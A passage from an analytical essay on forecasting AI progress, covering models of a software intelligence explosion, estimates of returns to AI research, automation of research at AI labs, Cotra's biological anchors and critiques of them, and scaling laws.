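He preferred it because it never reaches infinity, and he thought it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. One can justify the equation by supposing that A counts AI researchers and that each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because everyone learns a little from everyone else. This justification is fragile because even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find would outweigh the logarithmic gain in productivity.

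### Ord's theorem

Most recent models treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord shows that the length of this cycle, called the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity.

Let T1, T2, T3 and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let each round add some amount to A. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

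- T1 + T2 + T3 + ... adds up to a finite length of time.
- The gains in A, added together, grow without limit.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time, infinitely many rounds happen by a finite date, and gains that grow without limit will have passed every level by then. Otherwise, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total.

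If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting at 2 with time measured in years, it reaches infinity after six months. If researchers can apply their gains only once a year, A instead goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in the fourth year. A still grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite in every year.

The size of the gains hardly matters to the theorem. Ord compares two processes. In the first, the nth round multiplies A by 2^A and takes 1/n of a year. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. Only the second reaches infinity in a finite time, despite its far smaller gains, because its rounds shorten very slightly faster.

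Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvements take seconds, such as rewriting the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, but they account for only a small part of AI progress. Better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines would take decades. He sketches a plausible course in which growth speeds up as machines take over the research, settles into a much faster exponential once generations can get no shorter, and then levels off.

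The theorem is a weaker guide to danger than it might seem. Hardly anyone who uses these equations believes that anything will actually become infinite. Growth can also keep accelerating with a fixed generation time, if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

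### What each doubling of chip density costs

Chips also became much harder to improve, which the simple loop ignores. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) is the source of the figure Thorstad cites, an eighteenfold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014. The paper divides research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an equivalent number of researchers.

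This rise has a surprisingly small effect on the loop. Over 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give roughly the same figure for computation per dollar.

Each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In the loop, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the calendar times run 18, 10.3, 5.9 and 3.4 months and so on, adding up to about 42 months instead of 36. The loop would stop accelerating only if every doubling took at least twice as much research as the last.

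There are two good reasons not to rely on this result. Much of the money went on equipment, as Chan and colleagues point out, so more or faster researchers alone would have achieved less. We also can't infer from the historical rate how difficulty will rise as transistors approach the size of atoms. But the calculation does show that progress can accelerate even if "ideas are getting harder to find". Whether it does depends on how fast they get harder compared with how fast the researchers improve.

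### The returns ratio

Economists usually write that comparison as

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × E^l

The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995. For AI, A is the quality of the software and E is research effort, measured as an equivalent number of researchers. The exponent l describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. If l is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If l is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. The larger the exponent b, the faster ideas run out and the more effort the next improvement takes.

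As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, better software supplies more researchers, so E = k × A for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = k^l × A^(1 + l − b)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate,

(dA/dt) / A = k^l × A^(l − b)

If l is larger than b, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If l is smaller, the growth rate falls as the software improves. Researchers call l/b the returns ratio, r, and progress accelerates only if r is above one.

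We can estimate the ratio r from history without knowing l and b separately. When software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. The chip figures give a ratio of about five by this method. Miscounting the researchers or mismeasuring quality therefore distorts the estimate directly.

### What the estimates say

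Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The estimates cover computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The central values, from 1.2 to 1.9, are very uncertain. The 90 per cent ranges for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values both above and below one.

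Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get l = 1.40 and b = 1.01, and then calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Software quality has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, so nine doublings take about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

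The value of 1.40 for l is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and Ord both state that standard theory caps l at one, since people working at the same time get in each other's way. The most likely explanation is that researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers, so the estimate of l includes progress that the extra computing power made possible. Chan and colleagues warn that this would raise estimates of r.

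How much the cap matters depends on what happens to b when l falls. The table compares three cases in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Assumption | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth rate rises tenfold after | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 1.40, b = 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| l = 1, b = 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | 26 months |
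| l = 1, b = 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% | never | never |

The middle row keeps the same r, which is reasonable if the data fix the ratio better than they fix either exponent. In that case, the cap delays the tenfold acceleration by about six months. The bottom row shows that if the whole error lies in l, r falls just below one and progress does not accelerate. The published estimates are consistent with both cases.

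The last column also shows where the figure of 17 months comes from. Li and colleagues calculate that the equation with these values reaches infinity at 19 months, so the tenfold acceleration falls in the steep final stretch, where the formula is least believable. By then each doubling takes about two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. To keep up, a three-month run would have to deliver about six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. Developers can also improve a model after its main training and shorten the training itself with more efficient methods, but nobody knows how much either would help.

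Li and colleagues' model never reaches infinity if a fixed time has to pass before improved software contributes to research, which agrees with Ord's theorem. The total number of doublings eventually grows by a factor of r during each delay. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total would grow by 39 per cent every three months, which is still extraordinarily fast.

They also let improvements arrive at random, as discoveries do. The explosion then has a range of possible dates, and as it gets nearer, the uncertainty stays about as large relative to the time left. A forecaster might be unsure by several months with a year to go, and by a similar fraction of the month with a month to go.

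### Weak points in the estimates

Ho and Whitfill write that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and they want companies and researchers to run experiments.

One problem is deciding which researchers to count. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field. A field defined too narrowly leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrowed, and one defined too broadly includes people who contributed nothing. This biases the estimate of r only if the number of people counted and the number who contributed grew at different rates, but in AI they probably did.

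Software quality is harder to define. The estimates measure how much less computation it takes to train a system to a given level, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation a finished system uses. These two kinds of efficiency may improve at different rates. Some methods also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train it with a great deal of computing power. If computing power stopped growing, such discoveries might stop too.

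Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out both improvements made after the main training and software that lets a model use tools, so they understate what researchers have achieved. Treating AI systems as equivalent to some number of average researchers also ignores the possibility that a brilliant researcher can achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

Economists tested the equation on industries that grew by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would involve far faster growth, and some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers are available. An r above one is evidence that acceleration is possible, but we can infer little from it about how long the acceleration would last.

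### Chips, money and the rest of the economy

Even if r for software is below one, progress could accelerate once AI also improves chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. Adding chip design raises it to about 75 per cent, and adding robots that build chip factories raises it to about 90 per cent. These estimates assume that AI has fully automated the work and that wars and regulation don't interfere. The 50 per cent figure is based on an estimated r of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

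Chips take longer to improve than software, but research on them has historically had much better returns. An intelligence explosion that needed better chips would therefore be slower to start but more likely to keep going, contrary to the usual view of hardware as a limit.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the equation to a whole economy. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no sector could produce it alone. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. That timing depends on trends in AI progress continuing, and Ord's point about generation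 time also applies, since it takes time to turn money into laboratories and factories.

### When faster researchers have to wait

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a larger workforce doesn't create more of it. Economists often combine two such inputs with a formula in which a number, ρ, measures how well one can replace the other:

progress = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

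When ρ is negative, each input limits the other. If both start at 1 and ρ is −0.2, then as labour grows without limit, labour^ρ shrinks to zero and progress approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar result, a maximum speed-up of about 30 times from an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. That limit would still allow a year's progress in about 12 days.

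Smaller speed-ups raise the same issue. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's claim that AI would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did then to double the overall speed of progress. If that help was a fourfold gain, researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood guesses that about five times as fast would be enough, and thinks another group's forecasting model implies about eight. People this close to the work differ by a factor of eight, so nobody can convert a company's reported productivity into a rate of AI progress with much confidence.

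### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The standard equation doesn't distinguish improvements that make AI cheaper from those that make it more capable. Cheaper AI lets a company run more copies, and Chan and colleagues estimate how many. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a word or piece of a word). In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand researchers such companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's systems.

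*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* argues that having more researchers cannot make up for a lack of ability. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore splits research into tasks and tracks both the share of tasks that AI can do at all and the amount of work that a given stock of computers can do on them.

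Research output is limited by both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it can supply. If AI can do half the tasks, people have to do the rest, and with the paper's values even unlimited free AI would raise output only about sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold. If AI could do every task, but a company's computers could supply only as much work as its human staff, output would only double. A software explosion needs both limits to rise fast enough, so the paper calculates two returns ratios, both of which must exceed one.

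Its central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of its simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of them. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency has improved differ by a factor of ten. Explosions never occur in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but they occur in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

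The 49 per cent figure is best read as a sign of how little can be concluded from the data. The paper also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and including it could only lower the figure. The paper's more useful result is that a forecaster would learn most from measuring how fast a system of fixed ability gets cheaper to run, a measurement that companies could make today.

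### Growth that stays exponential

The computer scientist Edward Felten thinks that even these models predict too much. In a 2018 series for Princeton CITP, he argues that the growth rate of machine intelligence cannot become infinite, and takes exponential growth as the obvious alternative. Exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A savings account that pays 1 per cent interest grows exponentially without making anyone suddenly rich. He reckons that computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human life, because people have trouble turning computation into things they value, such as health.

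He then considers a slower case, in which designing better machines resembles chess. Exponentially more computing power has raised chess ratings only linearly, so a machine's rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time T would then grow like T × log T, which is close to linear. From T = 10 to T = 100, it would increase twentyfold, compared with tenfold under linear growth.

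Felten moves too quickly from ruling out infinite growth to ruling out anything faster than an exponential. Kurzweil's double exponential outpaces an exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, and so does any process in which gains per round keep rising but each round takes some minimum time. Even a hyperbola could accurately describe several years of progress before a limit stopped it. The comparison with Moore's law also concerns growth that people produced, and the rate of that growth stayed roughly constant.

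Felten's point about chess is harder to dismiss. The estimates of r are about software efficiency, and nobody has shown that doubling efficiency doubles the ability to design AI. Chan and colleagues call it "frustratingly" unclear how A should weigh efficiency against capability. If design ability rises only with the logarithm of efficiency, an r above one for a workforce of copies would not hold for a workforce of better minds. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible, based on his knowledge of computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require, but admits that nobody can know for sure.

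### How much of the research machines do

In all these models, acceleration depends on how much of the research AI has taken over and how fast that share grows. By late 2026, two companies were publishing figures on this.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the estimate of 26 per cent for August, based on ratings of the work by the company's own models. A share of that size has a modest direct effect. If the other 74 per cent takes people as long as before, research can go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, even if the automated part takes no time. As with thinking time in chip making, this limit rises slowly at first and very steeply as the automated share nears 100 per cent.

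The kind of work matters too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. Machines have advanced furthest in engineering, where results are easy to check, but they have also begun to do some research. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can be less strict than the conference.

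OpenAI reported in September that its AI agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this does not mean they produced three times as much research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, according to Fortune (2026), and some teams stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems because agents now dealt with them. But the company's computing power had also grown, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once, and people chose the research priorities.

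OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, reports a more direct measure, the share of tasks that agents finish without help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If research tasks depend on one another in the way the task-based model assumes, the pace of research will be limited mostly by the kinds of work that agents do worst.

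## Whether computing power predicts machine intelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic can now measure how much research their systems do, but earlier forecasters had only the trend of falling hardware prices. To predict from this trend when human-level AI would arrive, they needed to know how much computing power intelligence requires, and the human brain was their only example. They estimated how many operations the brain performs each second, then projected the year a computer would match that rate. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 starts from such an estimate, though the method is older than his books.

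### From the retina to a date

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina sends out signals along about a million nerve fibres, each of which reports edges and movements in its own patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, as Moravec (1998) explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. Matching the retina therefore takes

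1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴.

In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). Both methods are reasonable, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

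*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from its synapses, the connections between neurons. Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and gave the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, as 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure might be much lower, since many neurons seem to duplicate one another's work, and took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low estimate.

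| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | about 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1997, low | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1997, high | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |

Moravec's date for a machine that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second is more than twenty years later than Bostrom's, because Moravec was estimating when an ordinary buyer could afford one and Bostrom when anyone would have one.

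The waiting-time formula, t = d × log2(N/N0), reproduces Bostrom's later dates. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Getting from there to 2.5 × 10¹⁷ takes

log2(2.5 × 10¹⁷ / 1.5 × 10¹²) = 17.3 doublings

If the doubling time is one year, the wait is 17.3 years and ends in 2015. If it is 18 months, the wait is 26 years and ends around the start of 2024.

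If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Bostrom thought, the forecast date is 3.3 doublings later, which means 3.3 years at the faster pace and five at the slower. The thousandfold gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ shifts the date by only 10 to 15 years. The method's great attraction was that a forecaster could be badly wrong about the brain and still get a useful date, but that holds only if computing power is all that machine intelligence still lacks.

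Hardware reached the predicted speeds roughly on time. By 2004 several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations per second, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom assumed a two-year doubling time and expected supercomputers to reach his high estimate before 2019. They did, but neither they nor the 2004 machines had anything like human intelligence.

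Moravec's explanation was that AI researchers could not use the fastest computers. The robot vehicles he described in 2004 ran on about a billion operations per second, which he considered the brainpower of a guppy. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he had argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware, and Bostrom also allowed up to ten years for researchers to get access to the hardware. The boom in deep learning after 2012, which began when researchers moved to graphics processors, fits this explanation well. But the explanation also implies that the date of human-level AI depends on research budgets as much as on hardware progress.

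### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer as fast as a brain might be able to run a mind, but developers would first have to create that mind. They create today's AI systems by training neural networks on huge numbers of examples, which takes far more computation than using the trained network once. So in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model. She counted a model as transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

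Cotra produced six estimates, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Three of them assume a network that does about as much computation as the brain, but they differ in the network's horizon, which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. Each training example takes little computation if success shows within a second, but a month's worth if it shows only after a month. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

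She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. A guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, sets out her main assumptions:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025.
- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years.

Together these come to about 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. The most heavily weighted anchor, at 3 × 10³⁴ operations, was 38 doublings away. At 1.3 doublings a year, that takes 29 years, which gives 2049. The last column of the table repeats this simplified calculation for each anchor.

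| Anchor | Training has to match | Weight | Operations | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes by age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2033 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 15% | 10³² | 2043 |
| Genome | Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ | 2046 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 |
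| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2056 |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2066 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that every anchor is too low. Her full model had spending rise faster before 2025 and capped the trends, for example by limiting a developer's spending on a training run to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Its median date for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and it gave about an 8 per cent chance of arrival before 2030.

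Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that training a network ten times the size of a human brain on tasks lasting days or months would take so much computation that it would cost about a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky answered in 2021 with an imagined history of such forecasts, from Moravec's to Cotra's. He argued that they all fail because the computing power a mind requires depends on how much its designers know, which was also why he had given up his own. Forecasters can chart the growth of available computing power, but not the growth of that knowledge or how much computing power a mind requires at each level of it. The brain is one design, which evolution produced without any understanding, so its requirements reveal very little about what engineers will need.

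Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains obviously use energy in different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently. Comparing their computing power seems more sensible than comparing their energy use only because nobody knows in detail how either turns computation into thought.

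Cotra had allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought a steady rate of improvement misrepresents how new methods work. If the computation required halved every two to three years, people using only the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers. He expected the builders of human-level AI to use computation in a way the report did not describe.

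He also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's rounded median did.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that the method gives a rough upper limit on the date. If training a huge network by brute force becomes affordable in 2050, somebody will do it then unless they have already found a cheaper way, so new methods could only bring the date forward. On Platt's law, he pointed out that "a few decades" had been a fairly good forecast for the past few decades, so resembling Moravec's forecast did not discredit the report.

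This is a good defence of a weaker claim than the report made. Cotra recommended reading her results as a rough central estimate, because other obstacles might cause delays that offset the gains from new methods. Treating them as an upper limit also assumes that the brute-force route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that networks of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however large developers made them. Events have favoured Karnofsky and Cotra on that point. Developers have added new training methods, but larger networks of the same general kind kept improving well past the level at which Yudkowsky expected them to stall.

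### How the 2020 forecast has fared

Few forecasters still consider a median of 2050 plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, examines how Cotra's report could be right about most of the points its critics disputed and still be about twenty years off. Progress came through larger training runs, and Cotra was close on both spending and the price of computation. But she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's data show a gain of 200 per cent, a tripling.

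Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can improve faster at a narrow task with a clear test, but wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part of the forecast. Her adjustment accounts for a bit less than a third of the error. The study implied 0.75 doublings of efficiency a year and she used about 0.4, but tripling every year equals 1.6 doublings. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, with faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

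In Epoch AI's data, the computation used in training grows 3.6-fold a year. With the tripling in efficiency, total growth is 10.7-fold a year, or 3.4 doublings instead of 1.3. At that rate, the six anchors in the table become affordable between 2025 and 2037, with the medium-horizon anchor in 2031. Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023, and John Crox made a similar correction to it in 2025, which moved the median from 2043 to 2030.

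At this speed, the choice of anchor hardly changes the forecast. The highest anchor requires ten trillion times as much computation as the lowest, yet the dates they give are only about twelve years apart. Critics spent much of their effort on the comparison with evolution, which assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem, pointing out that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

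Crox's date of 2030 should not count as a success for the method yet. He used growth rates that people had already measured, and transformative AI has not arrived, so the date is unconfirmed. It agrees with other recent forecasts, but this is weak support because those forecasters have watched the same trends.

Yudkowsky was partly right. He had said that ignorance about methods would ruin the forecast, and its number for methods did ruin it. He also expected AI sooner than the report's forecast. But the number for methods turned out to be measurable, and Astral Codex Ten argues that no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra assumed. The largest change, training models to reason at length before they answer, built on the existing networks.

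Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on a better illustration of Yudkowsky's objection, found by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra assumed that AI would be 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have produced much the same figure in 2000 or 2040, even though AI algorithms would be completely different.

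In another comment on the Astral Codex Ten review, a reader suggests that social pressure may have more or less fixed the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date reasonable, without intending to deceive anyone. Nobody can test this, but it is a danger in any model with so many uncertain inputs.

Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040 by 2022, and her timelines have since shortened much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She now reasons from how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, without reference to brains.

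### How little of the growth comes from cheaper chips

The computation in a training run depends on how much a developer spends on chips, how much computing speed each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. Only speed per dollar is related to Moore's law. Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra's forecast for it, a doubling every 2.5 years, was close to what happened. That rate is about 1.3-fold a year, so higher spending and longer runs must account for the remaining 2.7-fold or so of the 3.6-fold annual growth in training computation.

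| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Doublings per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.3-fold | 0.40 | 12% |
| Higher spending and longer runs | 2.7-fold | 1.45 | 42% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0-fold | 1.58 | 46% |
| Total | 10.7-fold | 3.4 | 100% |

Over six years, cheaper computation alone would give developers about five times as much computing power. All sources of growth together give them the equivalent of 1.5 million times as much. Even if price-performance had doubled every two years, the old pace of Moore's law, it would account for only about 15 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown in chip manufacturing has therefore had little effect on AI progress so far.

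Moore's law was still necessary for all this. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, computation becomes about a million times cheaper in forty years. No AI developer could have made up that difference by spending a million times as much. Cheaper chips may also matter more in the future, because spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

The figure for algorithms is the least certain in the table. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would make algorithms almost 60 per cent of the total and cut the share of cheaper computation to 9 per cent. They put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability. According to Epoch AI, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year on this scale, which is the difference between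 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues then used data on training computation to estimate how much of the gain came from larger training runs, and attributed the rest to better software.

A figure calculated this way is only as accurate as the data on training computation, which companies rarely publish. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and outsiders had typically overestimated the computation used. If they overestimated it by more for recent models than for older ones, they attributed too much progress to computation and too little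 to algorithms.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the figure of 10²⁶ operations includes the training after pretraining. One reply notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. 10²⁶ operations is only a thousand times what it took to train GPT-3. If training efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2026, 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ with 2020 methods, and if efficiency grew sixfold every year, to about 5 × 10³⁰. Both figures are above Cotra's lowest anchor and well below the next one.

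The effects of computation and algorithms are also hard to separate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new network design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Someone who measured only large runs would credit the whole fourfold gain to algorithms, even though it also required the extra computation. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

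### What scaling laws predict

The best evidence that computing power predicts anything about AI comes from scaling laws, which relate the computation used in training to a network's error. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln(p), and the average of these errors is called the loss. A loss of 1.1 corresponds to a perplexity of about three, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens.

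As developers use more computation, the loss follows a curve of roughly this form:

loss = E + k × C^(−a)

In the formula loss = E + kC^−a, C is the computation, and k and a are constants fitted to smaller training runs. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If a is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the avoidable part of the loss by 11 per cent, and halving that part takes about a million times as much. The gains are small but regular, so developers can use small runs to estimate how well a much larger one will do before they pay for it. Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool for this reason. However, the constants have to be fitted again when the methods change.

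In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on code they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second. The formula predicts no such jump if methods stay the same and computation grows steadily. Ord suspects that the jump is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this explains the jump.

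The slow years before 2026 show that loss is a poor measure of ability. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning, which taught models to reason through problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149.

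Even for pretraining alone, a scaling law predicts a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. A developer might correctly forecast a loss of 1.1 and still not know whether the model can prove a theorem or break into a computer network. When OpenAI published its curve, Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it.

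## Extrapolating measured AI ability

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so many forecasters measure ability directly and extrapolate the results. The measure they use most, from the evaluator METR, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people extend that line to predict when very capable AI will arrive, much as Kurzweil made predictions from the price of computation.

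### How METR measures a time horizon

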